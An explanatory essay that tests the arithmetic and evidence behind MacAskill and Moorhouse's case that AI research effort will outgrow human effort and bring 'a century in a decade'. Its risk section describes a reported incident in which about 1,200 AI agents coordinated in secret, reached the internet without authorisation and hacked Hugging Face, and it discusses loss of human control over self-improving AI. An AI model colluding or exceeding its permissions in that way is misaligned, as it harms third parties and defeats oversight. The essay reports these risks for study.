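# The growth of AI research effort relative to human research, and the case for an intelligence explosion

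## What is the claim, and what does it rest on?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress in AI happen in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s. A recent argument about it, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), starts from two growth rates. The paper estimates that each year human research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their average productivity, grows by about 4%, while AI research effort multiplies by at least 25. AI research effort is the research-relevant thinking that all running AI systems do in a period, measured as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much.

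Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published the paper in March 2025 through Forethought, a research organisation, and a version with full footnotes followed in June. They argue that once AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do (parity), total research effort would grow roughly as fast as AI research effort. They conclude that ten years would then probably bring as much technological progress as a hundred years at the recent average pace, which they call "a century in a decade".

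According to the paper's summary, AI effort is growing "more than 500x faster" than human effort. This is a ratio of growth rates, and it doesn't imply that AI does 500 times as much research as people do. Multiplying by 25 in a year is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% growth in human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the figure of 600 in a footnote.

### Models, compute and compounding

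A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the numbers through training, in which computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. Running the finished model, for example to answer questions or write code, is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, the arithmetic that chips perform, which costs money and uses electricity. The amounts have grown enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, as to train GPT-2 four years earlier.

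What makes AI research effort unlike the human kind is what can happen after training. A person takes more than twenty years to become a researcher, and the next person has to start again from the beginning. A finished model copies in the time it takes to move a file. The number of copies that can work at once depends on how much compute their owner has for inference and how much of it each copy uses, so the AI workforce grows when companies install more chips and also when models get cheaper to run. (The 25 is the product of these two trends, roughly 2.5 for the chips and 10 for the cheaper running.)

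With compounding, human effort takes nearly 18 years to double at 4% a year, while AI effort, growing 25-fold a year, doubles about every 11 weeks. Measured by doubling time, AI effort is growing about 80 times as fast as human effort, well below the 500 or 600 given by annual growth. Both ratios are correct, but the larger one depends on measuring growth over a year. Over a month, the same trends give growth of 31% for AI and 0.33% for humans, a ratio of 94. Doubling times are safer to remember because they don't depend on the measuring period.

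A small example shows why parity matters so much. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a start with one hundred thousand AI researchers of expert level, against roughly ten million human researchers. Suppose the first group multiplies by 25 each year and the second by 1.04:

| Year | AI researchers (human equivalents) | Human researchers | Total | Total compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
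| 0 | 0.1 million | 10 million | 10.1 million | |
| 1 | 2.5 million | 10.4 million | 12.9 million | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 62.5 million | 10.8 million | 73.3 million | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 1,563 million | 11.2 million | 1,574 million | 21 times |

In the first year, the AI workforce grows 25-fold, but the total research workforce grows by little more than a quarter. By the third year, humans make up a very small share of the total, which grows almost as fast as the AI workforce. AI effort can therefore grow very fast while the pace of science changes very little, until the two workforces are similar in size.

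### Five premises

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not number their premises, but the argument needs five.

1. AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort.
2. It will go on growing fast for years, up to parity and beyond.
3. AI will reach parity with human researchers.
4. More research effort brings faster technological progress.
5. Physical limits, such as slow experiments and scarce equipment, will not cancel the gain.

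Nobody expects AI research effort to keep rising 25-fold a year forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow by another factor of about 10,000 before they meet limits on electrical power and other inputs, probably within a decade. Their argument only requires that AI effort still be growing quickly when it matches human effort. They add that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would grow far more rapidly than it does now. This is true, but by their own reckoning that growth would be too slow to produce a century of progress in a decade. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, six times the human rate, which would multiply effort by about 9 over ten years. They estimate that a century of progress in that time takes a rise of about 600-fold, close to a doubling every year. Growth could slow by a factor of 24 and still meet that standard.

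Growth in AI research effort does not guarantee parity with human research, because a million copies of a system that cannot choose a sensible research direction still cannot choose one. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe parity as the stage at which AI systems can collectively do almost all of the thinking that research involves. They expect this within two decades, and possibly in a matter of years, because AI has improved quickly at scientific and programming tasks. They concede that success on short, well-defined tests is some way from doing a researcher's job.

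More researchers produce more research, all else equal, but progress speeds up by less than effort grows. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and people make the easy discoveries first, so each advance takes more effort than the one before. As a result, a tenfold speed-up in progress takes a 600-fold rise in effort.

Physical experiments limit how much extra research effort can speed up progress. Drug trials take time however many researchers there are, and a laboratory with a thousand times more researchers but the same number of microscopes will not produce a thousand times the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged. They add that the additional AI effort would go into designing better experiments and learning more from existing data.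 To allow for the physical limits, they round the required rise in effort up to 1,000-fold, then multiply by ten to get 10,000-fold. They assume the factor of ten rather than deriving it from evidence. A critic can accept both the growth of AI effort and parity but still reject the conclusion because of these physical limits.

### The feedback loop is not a premise

The list does not include a machine that improves itself, an idea many people associate with the subject. In a software feedback loop, AI improves AI software and the better AI then improves the software further, with no need for more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that such a loop would make progress accelerate once AI had taken over AI research. If it did, AI effort would grow faster and for longer, but their conclusion does not depend on it.

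The paper's conservative scenario assumes no feedback loop and that training runs have stopped growing by the time AI reaches parity with human research. Efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and inference compute still doubles annually, so AI research effort grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over a decade. Under the paper's model of technological progress, that growth produces more than three hundred years' worth of advance in ten years.

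When they announced the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse made the stronger claim that the result holds "even if scaling of compute completely stops in the near term". The conservative scenario does not quite show that, because it freezes only the compute for training, while the compute for running models rises a thousandfold over the decade. Without that rise, efficiency gains still multiply effort by about 10,000. That is the increase they require after allowing for slow experiments, so the stronger claim holds on their own numbers, but with no margin.

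One reader of the announcement found it odd to rule out self-improvement at all, since AI good enough to replace researchers would surely be put to work on AI. MacAskill answered that a self-improvement loop, in his sense, exists only if doubling the thinking more than doubles the output once AI has automated AI research. Weaker feedback is common and fades. The paper's footnotes cite the Xerox 914, a plain-paper photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, and presumably saved Xerox's own engineers time in designing the next copier, but no explosion in photocopiers followed. MacAskill added that even if AI never became cleverer than a human researcher, which he thought implausible, the quantity of AI research would still outgrow the supply of human research and speed up technological progress.

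### Good's idea, and what has changed since

The version with the loop is much older. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought an "explosive development in science" would follow, meaning one far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. An associate editor of the volume suggested, however, that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so hard that even a very capable machine would take a very long time over them.

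The term "intelligence explosion" comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Good held that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the reasoning step by step. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine more intelligent than humans could design a better machine than any that humans could design. Because humans designed the first such machine, it could design one better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how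 to keep it under control". Later writers often cut this proviso, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* keeps it.

Good's argument is about quality, with each machine cleverer than the last, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's is mostly about quantity. Chalmers calls growth in the number of artificial researchers a "population explosion" and traces the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes the same distinction when discussing recent mathematical models in which AI gets cheaper to run but not more intelligent, and prefers to call what they describe a "labour explosion". He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because developers could also work on making the systems more intelligent. MacAskill and Moorhouse say much the same about their figure of 25. Focusing on quantity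 has a practical advantage, since it doesn't require measuring intelligence far above the human level, which nobody knows how to do.

An intelligence explosion is different from a technology explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic acceleration of progress in AI itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term more loosely, for any very rapid and sustained rise in what AI systems can collectively do, and consider one more likely than not this century. A technology explosion is a large and sustained increase in the pace of technology as a whole, including medicines and materials. Either could happen without the other. In the conservative scenario, technology advances rapidly even though AI progress never accelerates. Conversely, Chan and colleagues allow that even AI far beyond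 human ability might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

### Why it counts as a catastrophic risk

Faster progress would bring cures and wealth sooner, but its speed is also the main reason for worry. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe three ways an intelligence explosion could cause severe harm. First, capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject each vaccine. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Second, humans could lose control of AI. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults,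 and a badly behaved system could corrupt the successors it helps to build. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity test, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Third, checks on power could erode. Courts, rival companies and rival states restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, which gives its rivals a reason to strike first.

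## What is AI research effort, and how can it be compared with human effort?

The first premise compares the growth of human and AI research effort, which requires a unit that fits both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a human researcher who works remotely and without advanced AI as the unit. Counting AI systems would not work, because a company can use the same chips to run a million small models or a thousand large ones. Counting hours would not work either, because a model can write in minutes what takes a person a day.

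If a laboratory of 100 scientists using AI gets as much research done as 130 scientists would without it, its AI research effort is equivalent to 30 scientists. We imagine these extra scientists working remotely because the measure covers the thinking in research, such as reading, planning, coding and analysis, but not physical work.

The definition is clear enough, but the number is hard to measure. To learn that the figure was 30, the laboratory would have to repeat the research without AI. Companies can count chips, copies and output much more easily, so MacAskill and Moorhouse work from the number of copies.

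### From copies to effort

AI research effort is the number of AI copies at work times the ability of each. MacAskill and Moorhouse get their growth factor of 25 by holding ability fixed and asking how many more copies the available chips could run each year. They assume that research keeps a constant share of this computing power, and that the extra capacity goes into running more copies rather than letting each one think longer. Finally, they assume in a footnote that effort rises in proportion to the number of copies, which they think is reasonable, though they admit there is "room for disagreement".

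The assumption that 25 times as many copies supply 25 times as much research effort requires only that extra copies duplicate each other's work no more than extra human researchers would. Effort is measured in human researchers, who also duplicate each other's work, so 25 times as much effort need not produce 25 times as many discoveries. But copies of one model might well duplicate more work than people do, because they have had the same training and so are likely to share blind spots and have the same ideas. If each doubling of the copies raised effort by 74% instead of 100%, 25 times as many copies would supply only 13 times as much effort.

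A more serious problem arises while AI can do only part of the job. Suppose AI can do the tasks that take up a fifth of every researcher's time, and people still have to do the rest. Researchers then spend all their time on the remaining four-fifths, and their output rises by a quarter at most. Ten million people with this help do the work of at most 12.5 million, so AI research effort cannot exceed 2.5 million human equivalents, however many copies are running. AI research effort grows in proportion to the number of copies only when AI can do nearly all of the thinking that research involves. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly apply the factor of 25 to that stage, but their summary states the comparison in the present tense. For today's systems, the figure describes the number of possible copies better than it does research effort.

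The assumption could also be too cautious, because smarter models may be worth more than extra copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a chess game from 1999. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat a team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. The example supports their view that ability can outweigh numbers, but it also counts against the footnote, because the tens of thousands of extra people did not strengthen the team in proportion to their number.

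Chan and colleagues have the same difficulty in the supplement to their paper, which treats two kinds of software improvement separately. The first makes a model cheaper to run, and halving the cost per copy allows twice as many copies. The second makes a model more capable, so someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers the improvement is worth. They assume that this number rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, but they call the assumption "potentially questionable" and note that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

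### Ten million people, growing at 4% a year

The human side needs a level and a growth rate, and these come from different sources. For the level, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2023), in *How many people in the world do research and development?*, and use a round ten million. An earlier draft, Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021), in *How many researchers are there in the world?*, shows how much the total depends on whom one asks and what one counts as research:

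| Who counts as a researcher | Worldwide total |
|---|---|
| Researchers whom employers report, in full-time equivalents (2013) | 7.8 million |
| All staff working directly on research, including technicians and managers, in full-time equivalents | 14 million |
| People whose main activity at work is research, extrapolated from a US survey of graduates | 35 million |
| The same, plus people for whom research is a secondary activity | 97 million |

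The growth rate of human research effort comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), an economics paper about why steady progress takes more and more research. The paper divides US spending on research (together with some other creative work, such as software, books and films) by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of "effective researchers" that the money could hire. Between the 1930s and the 2000s it rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this to 4% and treat it as an upper limit, because the world's population, which has to supply the researchers, is growing by only about 1% a year.

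Spending is a better measure of research effort than it may seem. If a country expands its research by hiring less able people, it pays them less, so they add less to total spending, though each would add as much to a head count as any other researcher.

The 4% figure comes from historical American data, but recent world figures are close to it. UNESCO reported in 2021 that the number of scientists worldwide grew by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, or 3.3% a year. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), world research spending grew by 4.9% a year after inflation between 2015 and 2023. Where researchers' pay rose faster than inflation, the number of people this spending could hire grew more slowly.

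The measured size of the US researcher population grew 23-fold over seven decades, not 100-fold as Chan and colleagues write, citing Bloom and colleagues. At 4.3% a year, a workforce takes more than a century to grow 100-fold. The error makes human growth look faster than it was, so correcting it slightly strengthens their contrast with AI.

### Better tools on one side only?

A cognitive science researcher calls MacAskill and Moorhouse's whole comparison inapt. The AI figure rises whenever chips become more plentiful or software improves. Human researchers also get more computing power and better tools every year, but the researcher objects that the human figure isn't adjusted for this.

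Two readers defended the comparison. The first doubted that a lack of computing power limits people nearly as much as it limits AI. The critic answered that if extra computing helps AI researchers analyse data and run simulations, it should help human researchers do the same, and that really valuable AI would become a tool for people. The second reader agreed that people would benefit, but said they could never share two of AI's advantages. AI can think much faster than a person (50 to 1,000 times, by this reader's guess), and more chips or better software provide more AI researchers almost at once.

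The second reader's point about chips seems right. An AI researcher can't exist without inference compute, so the compute isn't just a tool it uses. The human counterpart to adding inference compute is raising and educating more people, which the 4% does cover.

On tools in the ordinary sense, the critic is partly right. The 4% does include money for equipment, because Bloom and colleagues start from all research spending and not only from salaries. Dividing by wages then hides much of the improvement. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an essay for the OECD that borrows their title, gives an example with figures adjusted for inflation. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half of the money goes on salaries, it employs 500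 actual scientists in both years. But the other half, which pays for equipment and materials, has grown from $10 million to $40 million. Each scientist has four times as much to work with, and measured research effort has not changed at all. (In the accounts of Bloom and colleagues, the benefit of better equipment appears as more progress per unit of effort.)

Correcting for this would not come close to reversing the comparison. Suppose better tools made every researcher 10% more productive each year. Human effort would then grow by about 14% a year and double in five years instead of nearly 18. The AI workforce, growing 25-fold a year, would still double 24 times as fast. For human effort to keep up, tools would have to multiply each researcher's productivity by 24 every year.

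Unlike help from other tools, any help that AI gives a human scientist counts as AI research effort, because the unit is a person working without advanced AI. If AI makes people much more productive, as the critic expects, AI research effort grows.

### 600 times faster, or 82?

The headline ratio of 600 (24 divided by 0.04) depends on measuring growth over one year. Over two years, AI effort grows 625-fold and human effort grows by 8.16%, which gives a ratio of about 7,600. Over ten years, the ratio is roughly 200 trillion. The ratio rises with the length of the period because AI effort compounds at a faster rate, even though neither annual growth rate changes.

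Shorter periods bring the ratio down, and as the period shrinks towards zero the ratio settles at a fixed value. This is the ratio of the continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors:

ln 25 / ln 1.04 = 3.219 / 0.0392 = 82

The two doubling times are in the same ratio. The choice of measure matters most when comparing forecasts, because the yearly ratio exaggerates the differences between them:

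| AI effort multiplies each year by | Yearly growth compared with 4% | Continuous growth compared with 4% | AI doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 times | 18 times | 12 months |
| 5 | 100 times | 41 times | 5.2 months |
| 25 | 600 times | 82 times | 2.6 months |
| 50 | 1,225 times | 100 times | 2.1 months |

As growth goes from fivefold to fiftyfold, the first ratio rises by a factor of 12 and the second by a factor of less than 2.5. So even if 25-fold growth is too high an estimate and the true figure is fivefold, AI effort would still be growing 41 times as fast as human effort by the second ratio.

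### Growth rates need a starting level

Neither 600 nor 82 reveals how fast research as a whole is expanding. That depends on how much of it AI already does. If AI supplies a share *s* of all research effort at the start of a year, total effort by the end of the year has multiplied by

25*s* + 1.04(1 − *s*)

With a share of 1%, this is 0.25 + 1.03 = 1.28, so total effort grows by 28%. With a share of 50%, it is 12.5 + 0.52 = 13.02, so total effort grows about 13-fold.

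| AI's share at the start of the year | Growth in total effort that year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 10% | 3.4-fold |
| 50% | 13-fold |
| 90% | 23-fold |

When AI makes up 0.1% of research effort, its growth adds less to the total than the ordinary increase in human researchers does, but a small share can quickly become a large one. If AI effort grows 25-fold a year and human effort grows 4%, the ratio of AI to human effort multiplies by about 24 each year. A share of 1% therefore reaches one half in about 17 months, and a share of 0.1% in 26 months. A tenfold error in the starting ratio, whether from miscounting the AI or from choosing between 10 million and 97 million people, moves the date of parity by only nine months. If AI effort grew fivefold a year instead, the same error would move it by a year and a half. The date of parity therefore depends much more on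 whether the growth continues than on the exact starting point. But all of these dates assume that AI effort grows in line with the number of copies, which it cannot do while people still have to do much of the thinking.

### How many researchers could the chips support?

Nobody has a direct count of AI research effort, but it is possible to estimate how large a workforce existing computers could run. Chan and colleagues do this with tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word long. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens (ten trillion) a day. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and they take this as one researcher's working day. So:

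10¹³ tokens a day / (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million on one company's chips, twice the world's ten million human researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for the number of tokens in a researcher-day to be ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

Their method follows Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, which estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI estimated the supply of tokens in two ways. First, it divided the computing power of OpenAI's chips by the computation that GPT-5 probably needs per token. Second, it multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by perhaps 4,000 tokens each, then added a quarter for other customers. The combined estimate was about 19 trillion tokens a day.

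It is hard to decide how many tokens equal a day of a person's work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million workers. Another estimate uses tests by the evaluation group METR, in which GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. An older approach divides the computing power of the chips by a guess at that of the human brain, and gives only about 100,000 workers. These estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, too much to serve as a head count, but even the lowest is far above the roughly 10,000 people whom Epoch AI thought all the leading AI companies employed together.

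These figures measure capacity, not AI research effort. Most of OpenAI's tokens go to customers, who want help with emails and homework as well as science. Epoch AI stresses that its estimate applies only to tasks AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. The RE-Bench figure is also limited because a model that writes for eight hours has not necessarily done what an expert does in eight hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in early 2025 that AI matched the experts on that benchmark only when the time limit was about four hours or less.

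For these reasons, Chan and colleagues give their figure of 20 million on the condition that AI reaches expert level in AI research and costs no more to run than today's systems. The first systems to reach that level could be much more expensive. If they needed 100 times as much computing for each day's work, the same chips would support 200,000 researchers, a fiftieth of the human total but still many times the staff of any AI company. That gap might close quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and at that pace a 100-fold difference would disappear in less than two years. But those savings were on tasks AI could already do, and the cost of expert-level research will remain a guess until a system can do it.

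## Where does the figure of 25-fold growth a year come from?

The figure of 25 is the product of 2.5-fold yearly growth in inference compute and a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running a model of a given ability. The 2.5 comes mainly from chip sales, and newer data suggest it is a little low. The 10 has weaker support. It rests on one comparison of two prices and a rule of thumb about training, and better evidence published since points to about 3.

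The chain of estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has three steps:

- Training compute (4.5) × algorithmic efficiency (3) = effective training compute (13.5, which the paper gives as "over 10x")
- Effective training compute (10) → inference efficiency (10)
- Inference efficiency (10) × inference compute (2.5) = AI research effort (25)

If algorithmic efficiency triples, a developer needs a third as much training compute to reach the same level of performance. If training compute also grows 4.5-fold, "effective" compute grows 13.5-fold, because matching the new model with the old methods would take 13.5 times the original compute.

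### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

The 4.5 comes from Epoch AI, which estimates the compute used in notable training runs since 2010. Companies publish few of these amounts, so most figures for the largest recent runs are informal estimates. For 2022 to 2024 alone, the 90% interval for yearly growth is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that some recent estimates may rely on assumptions about other trends, including efficiency. If so, the 4.5 and the 3 are not fully independent.

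Later data support the number. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Spending and chip data give a similar estimate. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, so compute should grow about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49).

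Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. The usual method is to estimate how much of the improvement in models comes from growth in compute, and to credit algorithms with the rest. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months (reported in Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3. A similar study of image recognition found a halving every nine months, or a 2.5-fold gain each year.

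MacAskill and Moorhouse's own example, the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, suggests a slightly lower rate. At threefold a year, training would have become about 80 times as efficient over the four years between the two models. In a footnote, they instead estimate 5 to 50 times, partly because GPT-3 brought few new algorithms and partly because GPT-4 had reportedly finished training by August 2022. Over three and a half years, that is 1.6- to 3.1-fold a year.

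### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a laboratory with a small budget gains far less from better algorithms than one with a large budget, so efficiency does not simply triple every year for both. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. At small scale, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient in total as it was with an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each token, brings the gain to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from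 2012 to 2023.

Much of the missing gain appears when the models get bigger. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer, 3.7-fold to a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6-fold to everything else. Together these give about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The extrapolation is long, since none of their models had more than 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they admit that a small error in the measured trend for LSTMs would change the result a lot.

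Replacing 3 with 2.1 hardly affects the first step of the chain, because 4.5 × 2.1 = 9.5, which is still about 10. It matters more that the two factors are not independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) criticises multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency, and illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. If something like this is true, most of the efficiency gain would disappear once training compute stopped growing.

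The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. Relative to ordinary transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so their efficiency doesn't grow at all. A forecast of AI research effort depends on how fast developers will improve on the models they have now, and a trend measured against the models of 2012 may exaggerate that rate.

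### Twenty dollars to four cents

For inference efficiency, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a version of GPT-3.5 that scored 64.8. By early 2025, a customer could run Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that scores 73.0, for about $0.04 per million tokens. The price fell 500-fold in about 2.3 years, or roughly 15-fold a year, so their figure of 10-fold a year is conservative.

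But the price of a token can fall faster than the compute needed to produce it. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and the paper lists the older model at 175 billion parameters and the newer one at 8 billion. The arithmetic per token therefore fell about 22-fold, which leaves another factor of 23 in the price unexplained. Some of that is real efficiency, such as software that keeps the chips busier. The rest comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which don't reduce the compute that a copy needs. Based on the parameter count alone, efficiency improved 3.8-fold a year, or 5.5-fold if the period ends in September 2024, when the smaller model was already on sale at only a slightly higher price.

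One pair of models is also a very small sample, and the answer depends heavily on the task. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. A 10-fold gain is near the low end of that range, but Tadepalli explains that these price declines overstate efficiency gains. Besides changes in hardware and pricing, they include savings that developers get by spending more on training. A developer can train a small model for longer than would normally be worthwhile, or train it on the outputs of a larger one, and then run it cheaply.

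*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a later study also led by Hans Gundlach, corrects for some of this. It uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate what each model cost to complete a whole test, because a price per token can mislead when newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for a test of software repairs was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it rests on only 13 data points and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

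MacAskill and Moorhouse hold ability fixed, but companies often want the most capable model they have. In the same data, the cost of running the top-scoring model on these tests *rose* between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the newest models are bigger and produce longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in compute spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A company that always used the top model could therefore complete few more tasks than the year before, and perhaps fewer, although it would do them better.

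### Counting cheaper chips twice

If chips become twice as powerful for the same price and the models don't change, the price of a token halves. A company that spends the same amount on chips gets twice the computing power, so it can run twice as many copies. Multiplying the fall in price (2) by the growth in computing power (2) would wrongly give four times as many, because it counts the improvement in chips twice.

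When the 10 comes from prices, the calculation behind the 25 counts improvements in chips twice. The 2.5 measures growth in arithmetic operations per second, so it already includes those improvements, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at 1.35-fold a year per dollar. Removing them from the price trend leaves 10 / 1.35 = 7.4, which reduces total growth from 25-fold to about 19-fold. With the newer figure of 1.49, total growth is about 17-fold. The double counting therefore explains only part of the gap between 10 and 3.

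Competition explains some of the rest. OpenAI had few rivals in 2022 and could charge accordingly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the effect by looking separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Because many companies can offer the same open model, its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then divide by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper chips, and attribute what is left to better algorithms:

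- Science questions: 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (chips) × 1.15 (competition) = 5.3
- Competition mathematics: 3.3 (algorithms) × 1.43 (chips) × 2.5 (competition) = 11.7

The two tests give different estimates for competition but similar ones for algorithms. On the science questions, the 90% interval for algorithms is 1.5 to 6.8, which excludes the figure of 10. These estimates cover only models that were good value when they came out. Across all open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues find no clear gain on the science questions, perhaps because many developers had goals other than scoring well on that test at a low price.

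Prices may also become a worse guide to efficiency in future. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. A shortage could push prices up even while models get more efficient.

### The square-root problem

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the factor of 10 with a second argument that doesn't use prices. They write that effective training compute grows about tenfold a year, and that doubling it "very roughly" halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. But in a footnote to that sentence, they write that for language models, halving the cost takes four times the effective training compute, not twice.

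Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, whereas the compute needed to run a model depends only on the number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers get the best results from a given amount of training compute by increasing parameters and data at about the same rate. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens. If better methods cut the training compute needed for the same performance 100-fold, it is best to shrink both, to 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Training then takes 100 times less compute (10 × 10), but running the model takes only 10 times less.

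Inference efficiency therefore rises with the square root of effective training compute:

√10 = 3.2, and 3.2 × 2.5 = 8

With the unrounded 13.5 in place of 10, total growth comes to 9.2-fold. Either way it is about a third of the published figure.

The footnote contains one piece of evidence on the other side. Andy Jones found in 2021 that AI players of a simple board game needed 15 times less computing during play for every 10-fold increase in training computing. At that ratio, AI effort would grow 37-fold a year. But those programs chose moves by searching through possible continuations, and extra training reduced the search they needed. The paper is about language models, and the argument from parameters and data applies to them directly.

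Even the square root may overstate the growth. It applies when training becomes more efficient, but most of the tenfold growth in effective training compute comes from using more chips, which doesn't in itself make a model of the same ability smaller. A developer has to convert the extra compute into savings, by training small models for longer or by having large models teach them. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes between 10 and 100 times as much training compute. The upper end matches the square root, and the lower end matches the one-for-one exchange in MacAskill and Moorhouse's main text. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also quote an expectation from the same source that each such technique will save only about a factor of ten. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer would use up that saving in one and a half to three years. Without it, only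 the threefold gain in algorithms would contribute, and growth would be √3 × 2.5 = 4.3-fold a year.

According to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), the rate of algorithmic progress in inference is still unknown, and measured gains in parameter efficiency are about a tenth as large as the gains in data efficiency. The number of parameters affects how much a company pays each time it runs a model.

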